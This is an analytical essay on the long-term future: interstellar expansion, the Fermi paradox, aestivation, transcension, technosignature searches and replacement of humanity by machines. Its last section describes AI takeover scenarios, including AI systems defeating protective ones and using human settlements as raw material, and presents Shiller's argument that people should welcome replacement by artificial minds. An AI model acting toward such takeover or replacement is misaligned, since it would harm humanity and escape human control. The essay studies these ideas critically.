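Distance eventually removes most shared hazards. The expansion of the universe will cut clusters of galaxies off from one another in about 10^11 years (Sandberg 2018, *Space races*), after which no single event can reach them all. For a civilization to have an even chance of surviving until then, its average risk of being destroyed by a shared hazard would have to be about 1 in 1.4 billion per century. A flaw inherited by the civilizations in every cluster could still destroy each of them separately.

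### Getting there

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate what it would take to send a self-copying machine to every galaxy within reach. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mining equipment, which turns the planet into mirrors orbiting the Sun. The mirrors send back power for more mining, so the process accelerates and uses up Mercury in 31 years. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, then fire the probes, which need fuel only for braking. On arrival, each machine lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself and sends the copies to the other stars in its galaxy.

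The table shows how long the launch would need the mirrors' entire output, assuming the mirrors turn a third of the Sun's light into useful energy. The figures assume two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, to allow for collisions with dust.

| Braking rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram machine | Launch time, 500-ton machine |
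|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Energy is not the obstacle, because even the slowest launch would be brief by astronomical standards. It is more doubtful that the machine can be built. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and to automate any task they can perform. They defend the 30-gram figure by noting that the smallest acorns weigh a gram and can grow into oaks. But an acorn grows in soil and air that other organisms have prepared, and nobody has built a machine that can reproduce itself from bare rock. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* compares the gap between present research and a self-copying factory in space to the gap between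 a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory.

Settlements that depend on Earth would not help civilization survive a collapse there. Baum and colleagues point out that the missions now under discussion would die out when civilization on Earth did. In the settlement model, a Mars base that imports its computer chips is part of Earth's settlement, and a hundred such bases still leave n at 1. A base that could survive alone for ten years would be more useful, because its crew might resettle Earth after a pandemic. To be fully independent, a colony must make everything it needs, including the machines that make its machines, in a place where everyone dies if the air supply fails and there is no backup. The model also requires each colony to found more than one lasting successor on average, and there is no evidence yet about either rate.

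### What would be permanent

If expansion succeeds, descendants of Earth's civilization will always exist somewhere, but very little else has to be permanent. Once the clusters have lost contact, they need not share a government or any values. One might be a tyranny, another a republic, and a third a population of digital minds who earn only enough to keep running. Each could change from one of these conditions to another without the civilization as a whole leaving the expanding state.

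Once clusters are isolated, settlers from one can no longer repopulate another that has died out. An empty cluster then stays empty unless life evolves there again, and each inhabited cluster has a fixed stock of stars. Baum and colleagues expect matter in its present form to end in about 10^36 years, long after the last stars have burned out.

Anything that people want to be true of all their descendants therefore has to be fixed early, a point also made in an 80,000 Hours interview with Sandberg. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if groups rush to settle space independently, it could become far harder to agree on a ban on a powerful weapon or a pause for reflection. A ban may fail to protect anyone if even one distant colony rejects it.

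### Burning the cosmic commons

Competition might decide what the settlers are like. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines colonists who land at an "oasis", such as a star with usable material, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards new ones. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so whoever arrives first gets them. Colonies differ in their values and act independently. After enough generations, the colonists at the front are those whose ancestors acted in ways that kept them there, regardless of what the first settlers wanted.

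Suppose that, on average, two seeds from each oasis at the front survive to found new colonies. Colonists who launched a little sooner, with fewer resources, would have fewer surviving seeds, but they could still grow in number while moving ahead, and they would become the new front. Colonists would keep launching sooner until only one seed per oasis survived on average. A colony at the front may therefore use all its resources to launch a million seeds, of which only one survives.

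In the settlement model this is the case where b equals d, so any single line at the front eventually dies out. The front lasts only if colonists from just behind keep taking over. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Few colonists stay behind, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up. He says he has not modelled later, slower waves of settlers with other preferences, who might use what the first wave left. Without such settlers, the expansion would produce only a moving front rather than a civilization.

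Sandberg's main reply is that this selection needs many short hops. If probes can fly directly to distant galaxies, two or three generations might be enough to reach nearly every star, which leaves little time for values to change. Higher speed would still mean fewer probes. In Sandberg's calculation, a group that makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into launch energy sends them at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Cutting f from a half to a tenth raises the speed by 15%, from 87% to 99.5% of light speed, but leaves the group with one-fifth as many probes.

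A race need not lead to that much waste. If two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send a faster probe to every target, so the poorer one gains little by racing. Both groups also have reason to wait until their technology stops improving, because over a billion light years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Secrecy undermines this restraint, because the poorer group's best chance is to leave early and unseen. Hanson (2008) himself writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. That era probably comes before the first launch, while everyone involved is still close enough to negotiate.

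### Would the first owners keep their territory?

The race matters most if nobody can later take territory by force. Drawing on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, Wiblin considers a war between civilizations in two neighbouring galaxies. Each uses all the stars in its galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent. The attacker has three kinds of weapon.

Lasers powered by a whole galaxy could deliver 10^35 watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, and their beams would arrive without warning. But if the target is in a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, the attacker sees where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but not billions of habitats that keep changing course.

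Projectiles travelling at close to the speed of light can steer towards such habitats. But at 90% of light speed, the defender could have some 250,000 years of warning, and only has to push them slightly off course.

An invasion fleet has to slow down, which makes it easy to detect for thousands of years. It must also carry the fuel for braking, as Millidge explains in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that stopping one ton from 80% of light speed requires a launch mass of about 450,000 tons with a fusion rocket, but only about seven tons with antimatter.

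Like Ćirković, Sandberg expects defenders to be able to destroy whatever an invader came for, but the threat of doing so would not deter an invader whose goal was to kill them.

Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* applies the idea to single star systems, and adds that even later trades and gifts would depend heavily on who started with what. The argument is weaker at this scale. If two stars are four light years apart, an attacker's information about its target is only eight years old when the beam arrives, and a new colony may have no defences. The argument also assumes that known physics allows no better weapon, and it covers only physical force. An attacker might instead send a message that persuaded a colony's rulers or corrupted its computers, which would not require fuel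 to slow down on arrival.

Even a perfect defence secures only a civilization's borders. A galaxy that no outsider can conquer can still have a revolution, divide or drift in its values. Also, the more secure the first claim to a territory is, the more resources it is worth using to get there first.

### The empty sky

If expansion is feasible and lasting, the Fermi paradox needs an answer. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) notes that some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so any civilizations there would have had ample time to spread across the galaxy.

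Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever keeps visible, expanding civilizations so rare. His essay *The Great Filter* argues that unused resources should eventually attract colonists. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the galaxy has had 10 billion suitable planets and none has produced such a civilization. The chance per planet is then probably below about 1 in 10 billion. If one planet in a thousand reaches humanity's present stage, 10 million have done so, and the chance of going from there to visible expansion must be below about 1 in 10 million. If only one in 100 billion reaches this stage, the lack of visible civilizations is no reason for pessimism about humanity's chance of expanding.

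Armstrong and Sandberg make the puzzle harder by including other galaxies. Probes that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from over 2.5 million of those galaxies.

Bostrom points out that a filter ahead of us would have to leave almost every civilization like ours in some other lasting state. Asteroid strikes would miss some civilizations, and even a thousand collapses that each delayed expansion by a few thousand years would make no difference. A technology that almost every civilization discovers and is then destroyed by would fit better. A decision to stay at home would fit only if practically every civilization made it and stuck to it. Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless because, if life had begun there independently, the origin of life would be a less likely place for the filter, and more of the filter might lie ahead.

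### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) offers a more ambitious explanation, which starts from a different puzzle: why humans have appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some 2,000 times longer. If evolution has to pass six hard steps, it is a million times as likely to complete them on a planet that stays habitable ten times as long. Most advanced life should then appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars.

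"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" argues that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a species can see an empty sky only if it appears before they arrive. The paper calls these civilizations "grabby" and assumes that they expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, arise more often as the universe ages, and never die out unless others displace them.

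The model has three unknowns. The number of hard steps is estimated from the history of life on Earth, with six as a middle value. The frequency of grabby civilizations is estimated by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin, and their speed is estimated from the fact that none are visible from Earth. In a universe that did not expand, a civilization starting a billion light years away and spreading at half the speed of light would be visible here for a billion years before it arrived. At 90% of light speed, it would be visible for only about 110 million years, so an observer would be much less likely to see it before it arrived.

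From these values, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. They estimate that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. A civilization's expansion would then end at its border with another, long before it ran out of galaxies it could reach.

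The model assumes that expansion is permanent, so it cannot support that claim. It also differs from Hanson's earlier picture, in which colonists use up the best resources and move on. Its starting puzzle is weaker if planets around small stars are rarely habitable, or if Mills and colleagues are right to doubt that there were any hard steps. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that the speed estimate depends on how visible grabby civilizations are. If these civilizations change their regions only subtly, they could be expanding much more slowly, and astronomers might find their borders as long, faint arcs across the sky.

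*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) develops this objection, arguing that expansion by machines may leave only weak traces, so the absence of a visible frontier is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. That absence would still be evidence against civilizations that capture most of the light of whole galaxies. The paper recommends looking for objects as well as giant engineering works, and cites a proposal to search images of the Moon for alien artifacts. The criticism of the evidence is fair, but a theory in which expansion is hard to see is also hard to refute.

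The results of such a search would bear on humanity's own prospects. Assuming six hard steps, Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect at least one other civilization to have ever existed in this galaxy only if more than 10,000 stay small for each one that becomes grabby. Finding the ruins of a civilization that never left its own star would therefore be a bad sign for humanity's chances of spreading. A working probe on the Moon would be evidence that another civilization had managed to spread.

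## Civilizations that turn inward

Our failure to detect other civilizations would be less puzzling if advanced ones lost interest in the outside universe. A civilization might prefer simulated worlds (virtual retreat), move into ever smaller and denser machinery (transcension), or store its resources and go dormant until the universe is colder (aestivation, named after the summer dormancy of some animals). These states differ in how they could end, though writers often conflate them. The members of a civilization can tire of simulations, transcension may be irreversible if it leads into a black hole, and an aestivating civilization intends to wake.

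### Living in simulated worlds

The best argument for virtual retreat is that if people want experiences, company or knowledge, a computer at home may supply more of them than a distant planet could. Fast minds also have good reason to live close together, because they experience any signal delay as a longer wait. A digital mind running a thousand times as fast as a human one would wait about 8,500 subjective years for an answer from the nearest star.

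In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) argues that advanced civilizations will probably stay compact because they are more likely to use their existing resources better than to expand. He also finds a contradiction in how technological optimists usually describe the motives of postbiological civilizations. A desire for territory helped animals survive, but minds that can redesign themselves need not keep it.

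However, simulated worlds run on physical machines, which need energy. If each mind and its surroundings needed 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, the sunlight that reaches the Earth could support about a million times the present population. A population that kept doubling would reach that limit after 20 doublings, and would need the Sun's entire output after another 31. Retreating into simulations therefore only postpones the need for new territory, unless the civilization chooses to limit its growth.

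A population that limited itself would still have to survive the death of the Sun. It could move once, to a small star that burns for trillions of years, without becoming an expanding civilization. Protecting its machines from asteroids, faults and neighbours would be harder. A neighbour that had settled the rest of the galaxy would have about a hundred billion times as many stars to draw on.

The obvious precaution is to have settlements elsewhere. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* points out that a civilization could keep most of its activity at home while sending cheap probes, archives and seed systems to nearby stars. The civilization would then be expanding even if nearly all its members lived in simulations.

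Retreat is also easy to reverse as long as the inhabitants know about the outside world and can act in it. If they forgot that it existed, they could not choose to return, but they also could not repair their computers. Something outside would have to look after the computers for as long as the retreat lasted, and it would have complete power over the inhabitants.

### Smart's transcension hypothesis

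In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilization moves into "inner space", meaning ever smaller, denser and more efficient uses of space, time, energy and matter. The process ends in something like a black hole, which he thinks may be an ideal place to compute, learn, collect energy and meet other civilizations. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) traces the general idea back to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who thought that older civilizations had become a kind of "superreason" that humans cannot perceive.

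Inner space overlaps with virtual retreat. Smart's *The Goodness of the Universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021) includes growing powers of simulation, feeling and consciousness in inner space. But either could occur without the other. A civilization could live in simulations on large, inefficient computers, or it could build tiny computers and use them to run an empire.

For decades, engineers have fitted more computation into less space and used less energy for each operation, which is the trend behind the hypothesis. But the total energy used for computing has risen over the same period, because people found more uses for computation as it became cheaper. Smaller components are therefore poor evidence that a civilization will become smaller.

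The extrapolation to black holes is much more doubtful. A black hole with the mass of the Sun is about five million billion times as dense as diamond, and nobody knows how to build a computer from matter nearly that dense. Larger black holes are less dense, and one with the mass of about 140 million Suns would be only as dense as water. But a civilization would first have to expand across a large region to gather that much matter.

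Making small black holes would also take heavy industry. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) includes a proposal to focus intense bursts of light on a single point, since particles of light, unlike particles of ordinary matter, can share the same small space. The machine would need materials from space and a large fleet of robots, but only a small part of the Sun's output. Even if it worked, it would show only that a civilization could use black holes as tools, and would leave open whether it could live in one.

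Crossing the edge of a black hole is the closest thing in physics to entering an absorbing state, because according to general relativity nothing that goes in can come out. On known physics, a civilization that crossed would soon be extinct. Its members would reach the centre of a non-rotating black hole within about 15 millionths of a second if it had the mass of the Sun, and within about a minute if it were as heavy as the one at the middle of the Milky Way. A civilization could instead orbit just outside a black hole, where time passes more slowly than far away, but this would not be an absorbing state because it could still leave.

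Smart suggests that black-hole-like domains might connect a civilization almost instantly with all the others that have entered one. Because time passes more slowly near a black hole, a long wait for two black holes to merge could seem short to civilizations there. But this effect could not bring together civilizations in galaxy clusters that the expansion of the universe is separating forever.

Smart expects every civilization to take this path by analogy with biology. Identical twins differ in many details but pass through the same stages of development, and he thinks civilizations do too. But embryos develop reliably because natural selection has acted on their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. Civilizations have no known ancestry of this kind. Smart suggests that black holes may produce new universes, which would provide such an ancestry, but there is no evidence that black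 holes do this.

The hypothesis predicts that a civilization's stray radio, radar and television signals always stop as it matures. A few young civilizations might broadcast briefly or alter small parts of a few galaxies. Astronomers should also find fewer planets with signs of life in an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable zone, where the older civilizations have already disappeared.

None of these observations would be decisive. Stray signals could also stop because a civilization switched to cables or died out, and astronomers would have to detect some before they could watch them stop. A shortage of living planets nearer the centre of the galaxy might arise because stars explode more often there. Finding a large, old civilization that was still expanding would be much stronger evidence, but against the hypothesis.

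### Sleeping until the universe is colder

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that early civilizations expanded, secured their resources and then went to sleep. Their argument starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. An unknown bit may be 0 or 1, but an erased bit is always 0, so erasure lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much, and at temperature T this takes kT ln 2 of heat.

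A computer can avoid most of this energy use by keeping its intermediate results and then undoing them step by step instead of erasing them. But it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors or clears memory for new uses.

The radiation that fills space now has a temperature of about 3 kelvin, at which one joule is enough for about 4 × 10^22 erasures. The radiation cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin, created by the accelerating expansion. One joule will then be enough for about 4 × 10^52 erasures, which is where the paper's 10^30 multiplier comes from. The Earth's mass, converted to energy and used at that temperature, would allow more computation than the whole observable universe would today. The sleepers would have a reason to wake once the radiation reached the floor, because they would gain nothing by waiting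 longer.

The full multiplier is unrealistic because, at the lowest temperatures, a civilization spanning a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from one erasure. In a version that Sandberg and colleagues consider more realistic, the civilization runs on the output of one large power station and works at 10^−8 kelvin, a temperature that space will reach in about 270 billion years. Waiting would still multiply the available computation by about 300 million.

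A sleeping civilization would have to protect its resources. Sandberg and colleagues imagine autonomous machines that stop invaders, younger civilizations and any members who want to start using the resources early. They expect the matter to last fairly well. A typical star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light over its lifetime, so sleepers who could convert matter directly into energy would lose little by letting the stars shine.

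The value of waiting depends on how safe the resources are. The background temperature halves about every 10 billion years, so each wait of that length doubles the computation a joule can support. On average, waiting therefore yields more computation only if the chance of keeping the resources takes longer than 10 billion years to halve. A civilization that expected to lose everything once in a billion years would do better to start computing now.

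Even a successful sleep is a planned pause rather than an absorbing state. It becomes permanent only if something goes wrong, such as the guards failing to wake anyone, and the civilization has then gone extinct.

### Why there may be no need to wait

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's principle but deny that it gives civilizations a reason to sleep now. The entropy from an erased bit can go into any system below its maximum entropy, not just the background radiation, and the present universe is full of such systems.

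An engine running on the heat that flows from a hot rock to a cold one can power a computer as it erases bits, and push the unwanted entropy into the colder rock, until the rocks reach the same temperature. With an ideal engine, the number of erasures depends only on how far from equilibrium the rocks were at the start, so a civilization that waited for space to cool would gain nothing.

Waiting helps only after a civilization has used up all such differences within its matter. Suppose everything it owns is at one temperature, T_R, and it has only the colder background, at T, to work against. The number of bits it can erase is then

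N = [C/(k ln 2)][T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)],

where C is the heat capacity of its matter. If T_R is 300 kelvin and the background is at 3, the second bracket equals about 94. If the civilization waits until the background has cooled to 0.003 kelvin, the bracket equals about 100,000. A civilization that starts at once and keeps computing as the background cools gets only the first 94. In this situation Sandberg and colleagues are right that patience pays.

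Bennett and colleagues add that even this civilization could avoid waiting if it could still find unclaimed matter. It could build large containers to trap background radiation, then transfer entropy to that radiation. Aestivation becomes worthwhile only when a civilization controls and has exhausted all the matter it can reach. Until then, the cooling of the universe gives it another reason to expand, since even cold, inert matter would be useful as insulation.

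The hypothesis no longer explains why we see no other civilizations, because the universe is nowhere near exhausted. It may still describe a late stage in the life of an expanding civilization, but even that is uncertain. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model, like the one they attribute to Sandberg and colleagues, treats the background as an unlimited heat sink, and that a more realistic model might overturn both conclusions.

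Another reason a civilization might use little power is that it is saving energy by computing very slowly. Bennett and colleagues note that real computers also waste energy through something like friction, and waste less per operation when they run slowly. A civilization short of energy but not of time might therefore compute this way now and be almost as hard to see as one that was asleep.

### One faction is enough

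All three ideas face the objection that not everyone has to turn inward. Suppose a civilization contains 1,000 independent groups, and each has a 99.9% chance of never leaving to settle other stars. The chance that none ever leaves is about 37%, and with 10,000 groups it is about 0.005%. Even if most groups stay in their simulations, the civilization can still spread to other stars through those that leave.

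The objection is stronger when turning inward is meant to explain why we see no other civilizations, because every civilization within reach must then have turned inward. Bostrom writes that "It takes but one match to start a fire". He adds that a civilization content to stay at home might later decide to expand.

One possible answer is that all advanced minds come to want the same thing. Smart calls civilizations that resist transcension developmental failures and expects them to be very rare. Rarity is not enough, because an embryo that fails to develop usually dies, but a civilization that failed to transcend would have the rest of the galaxy to itself. A footnote in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) suggests a mechanism for convergence, in which digital minds in close contact might exchange so many thoughts that they merge into one. This might unite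 a compact civilization, but anyone who had already travelled a few light-years away would be out of close contact. The same paper suggests that small, slow probes could carry whole populations between the stars almost undetectably, so a civilization that shrinks could still spread.

The other answer is enforcement. Sandberg and colleagues accept that civilizations are unlikely to all choose sleep, but propose that a large, old civilization could impose restraint on its own members and on younger species, for example by forbidding anyone to launch self-copying probes.

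This would work only if the guards could stop every departure, which would make whoever commanded them a singleton. The inward state would last only as long as that control did. The guards could not turn inward, since they would have to watch the outside world and stay ahead of anyone trying to escape. To restrain other species as well, they would already have had to spread across the region they policed.

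If humanity lives in such a region, the guards have allowed it to evolve and build spacecraft. They would eventually have to limit its technology or bring it into their own system. Launching a self-copying interstellar probe would therefore test for a ban, since nobody would be enforcing one if the probe and its descendants settled the galaxy unhindered.

### Looking for inward civilizations

Astronomers can look for the energy that an inward civilization uses. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilization might surround its star with solar collectors, an arrangement now usually called a Dyson sphere. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains that any such structure would give off waste heat. At ordinary temperatures it would glow in the infrared.

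In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed search of whole galaxies. They modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies and found that adding Dyson spheres did not improve the fit for any of them. By adding artificial signals to the data, they found that they could detect a civilization using 4% to 5% of the starlight in galaxies with little star formation. In star-forming spirals, where dust also glows, it would have to use about 20%.

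Curtis and colleagues conclude from this, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain civilizations using a quarter of their galaxy's starlight. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covers about 20,000 galaxies and reports limits of 1.7% to 2.9% of starlight. Curtis and colleagues object that these limits use the Milky Way's brightness as the standard for every galaxy, and that the sample leaves out the kinds of galaxy in which waste heat would be hardest to recognize.

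These searches are good evidence against civilizations that fill a galaxy with warm computers that use a lot of power, but they cannot detect a civilization that stays around its home star. Curtis and colleagues estimate that their method, used from the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, would miss even a complete Dyson sphere around the Sun because it would be about ten times too faint.

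Searches of individual stars can find such a civilization if it is close enough. Project Hephaistos examined about five million stars within 1,000 light-years and in 2024 reported seven small stars with more infrared light than expected. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, describe James Webb Space Telescope observations showing that the extra light from two of them comes from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports an estimate that such galaxies are common enough to explain all seven. The search covered only about 0.005% of the stars in the Milky Way, so ruling out every candidate would not rule out such civilizations elsewhere in the galaxy.

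Cold civilizations are harder to find. The method of Curtis and colleagues works for collectors warmer than about 100 kelvin, and an efficient civilization would prefer to be colder. They describe an earlier search by the astronomer Brian Lacki for galaxies hidden completely behind material only slightly warmer than the background radiation. He found none among about three million, but his result does not cover galaxies only partly hidden. *Megastructures of type-III civilizations orbiting galaxies* (2025) proposes that a civilization could build in cold space, several times farther out than its galaxy's edge. Astronomers might detect these structures by how their gravity bends light from objects behind them.

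Radio searches have the opposite limitation, since they depend on a civilization broadcasting. According to *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025), there is at most about one extremely powerful narrowband beacon per million galaxies. A civilization absorbed in its own simulations would have little reason to build one. Silence is therefore expected whether every other civilization has turned inward or none exists, so it does not favour either explanation.

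Aestivation is easier to test than the other two ideas, because some civilizations would have to do visible work before going dormant. If they valued all forms of mass and energy, they would try to keep galaxies from colliding, since collisions scatter matter into space. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that moving one galaxy to avoid a collision over a billion years could take as much power as 500 trillion Suns emit. Civilizations that wanted to stay in contact would also pull distant galaxies together before the expansion of the universe separated them. Astronomers have seen neither activity, so any dormant civilizations nearby probably care only about their own region or do not mind losing contact.

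## Machine successors

Machines could exist in several of the end states described so far. Digital minds might compete forever at low wages, obey a singleton, settle other galaxies or live in simulations around their home star. Replacement by machines is a separate end state only if the makers can never return.

### From *Mind Children* to a postbiological universe

In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) traces worries about replacement back to Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines were gaining ground on people. In 1966 MacGowan and Ordway argued that any society that builds highly intelligent automata must expect them to dominate it. The only protection they saw was to keep the automata much less intelligent than their makers and regularly destroy them or clear their memories.

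In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that within a century machines would become as complex as people and then surpass them, and that humanity would lose its place to "its own artificial progeny". He welcomed this prospect and thought people could be proud of such descendants. His article *After Life* (1989), adapted from the book, describes learning as a faster kind of evolution. Natural selection took about three billion years to assemble the roughly one billion bits in human DNA, whereas a brain can store new information within a lifetime.

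Dick extended the idea to the whole universe. He estimates that the oldest civilizations could be between 1.7 and 8 billion years old. Over such periods culture changes much faster than biology. He predicts the direction of this change with an "Intelligence Principle", which holds that a society will improve its intelligence wherever it can, because failing to do so puts it at risk. He concludes that a civilization that survives for more than a thousand years after inventing computers will almost certainly have become a machine civilization. If it then lasts a billion years, it is biological for only a millionth of its life, so only about one civilization in a million would be biological at any given time.

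This ratio assumes that civilizations usually survive the change, but the conclusion holds up fairly well without that assumption. Suppose civilizations arise at a steady rate, and only one in a million outlives its first thousand years and then lasts a billion more as machines. There would still be about as many machine civilizations as biological ones. The Intelligence Principle is the weaker part of the argument. Dick admits that nobody has a theory of cultural evolution that could support such a prediction, and that he is extrapolating from current trends. A world government that banned AI research would violate the principle, and it would have no rivals to fall behind.

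### Why machines do not explain an empty sky

An AI that destroyed its civilization would still be there afterward. Machines tolerate vacuum, radiation and long journeys much better than living bodies do, so a civilization of machines should find it easier to spread. Dick accepts that roaming machine probes might raise the Fermi paradox again in a new form. Replacement by AI, which people sometimes suggest as the reason we see no other civilizations, could therefore serve as the Great Filter only if the machines also died out, stayed at home or remained hard to see.

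Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, offer a reason why machine civilizations might be hard to see. Like the case for aestivation, their argument starts from the fact that a joule supports more computing in a colder place. Starlight keeps the inner galaxy relatively warm, so they expect machine civilizations to move outward. In the outermost regions, the computing a joule can support rises with the square root of the distance from the galactic centre, so a computer four times as far out could do twice as much with the same energy. Exploding stars are also rarer there, and more of the gas is still unburned fuel. The civilizations would stop where matter became too thin to be useful. They would be compact, more like city-states than empires, and most searches have looked elsewhere.

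The explanation rests on eight assumptions. Several are common in science, such as that the laws of physics hold everywhere and that the Earth is not special. Others are that travel between the stars is always slow and resource-intensive, and that engineering on a scale much larger than a planetary system always takes substantial resources. The last, which Ćirković and Bradbury call the most controversial, is that advanced civilizations all tend to maximize the efficiency of their computing.

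Efficiency would not hide machine successors that also wanted to compute as much as possible. They could put their computers at the cold edge of the galaxy and still send machines to collect fuel from the rest. Bennett and colleagues objected to sleeping until the universe cools because a civilization can get rid of entropy in any matter that has not yet reached equilibrium. Their objection also weakens the case for moving to the edge. A single group that preferred growth to efficiency could also fill the regions the others had left.

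### Four routes to replacement

Humanity's own replacement could happen by merger, handover, competition or force, and the route affects how much of the earlier civilization continues.

In a gradual merger, people become the machines. *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes Moravec's version, in which a simulation takes over from one small clump of brain cells, then the next, until the whole mind runs on a computer and the old body is disconnected. The inventor Ray Kurzweil likewise expected people to have their brains scanned willingly. Memories, friendships and languages would carry over, and there would be no date on which the old civilization ended.

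It is harder to say whether the people themselves survive. Moravec stipulates that his patient stays conscious throughout, but an observer could not check this. If each replacement part did the same job as the cells it replaced, the patient would go on reporting that all was well, even if experience had faded. A society could therefore complete the merger, with everyone apparently satisfied, and wrongly believe that its people had survived.

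In a deliberate handover, the makers and the machines remain separate beings, and what continues is whatever the makers manage to teach the machines, as with children. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) describes a scenario in which humanity dies out by having fewer children, without killing or compulsion, while its artificial offspring keep the last generations company. If each generation were half the size of the last, eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. For most of that time, people could still change their minds if the machines let them.

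Competition could displace people without anyone choosing that outcome. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each buys from the other, and both could keep growing without a human customer. Firms, contracts and machinery would survive but would no longer serve people. The example leaves out the companies' owners, who could stop the loop as long as courts and police obeyed them. It therefore describes a late stage of losing control.

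Bostrom distinguishes two ways for people to be outcompeted. They might lose their resources and die out, or survive without declining in number while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. In the second case, the old civilization continues as a small part of a much larger one. Bostrom still counts this as a disaster if the competitors have lost what makes life worthwhile, because they would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

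A violent takeover preserves the least of human civilization. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, suggests that AI systems with no scruples about human life and property might defeat those built to protect people, and then use human settlements as raw material. He compares them to "Spiegelman's monsters", strands of viral genetic material that shed most of their genes in a laboratory because shorter strands replicated faster. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike molecules, AI systems that keep their promises might band together against those that do not. They might also start with far more resources. If the unscrupulous systems won, they would probably keep human science and engineering, which are useful, but might have no reason to keep anything else.

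### Could the makers return?

Human extinction is normally permanent because nobody is left to undo it, but machines that replaced humanity could reverse it. A machine civilization that had stored human genomes could grow new people and raise them using recordings of the old culture. It might also have kept some humans alive all along. Shiller allows that a small number could live on in a few communities for the sake of diversity. Machines that kept humans for a museum, for research or because of a promise to their makers would also prevent extinction.

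Bringing back human beings would not by itself restore human civilization, however. People bred and fed by machines would depend on them completely. For humans to govern themselves again, the machines would have to give up power or lose it. If the machines lost it in a sudden breakdown, the people left would be like survivors of any other collapse, and they might never have run a farm or a power station.

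The machines could also die out after their makers. Dick calls them effectively immortal, since they can repair and update themselves and pass on everything they know. These abilities protect them from aging and forgetting, but much less from a war among themselves or a flaw they all share.

Suppose, for illustration, that in each century a machine-only civilization has a 0.01% chance of restoring a self-governing human society and a 0.03% chance of dying out. One of the two happens after 250,000 years on average, with a 25% chance that restoration comes first. The restored society might build new machines and lose control again. The civilization would then alternate between biological and machine rule until something destroyed it, and neither kind of rule would be absorbing.

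Spreading to many stars could greatly reduce the chance that the machines die out, but it would also make a restoration more likely, since any settlement could decide to bring humans back. Replacement is permanent only if no group of machines ever restores its makers. That requires either aims that never drift or the loss of all the information needed to make a human being.

### Would replacement be a loss?

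Shiller, a philosopher, argues that under the right conditions people should want their species to be replaced. He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that match ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as aging, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy. Resources are finite, and artificial beings could get better lives out of them than humans do.

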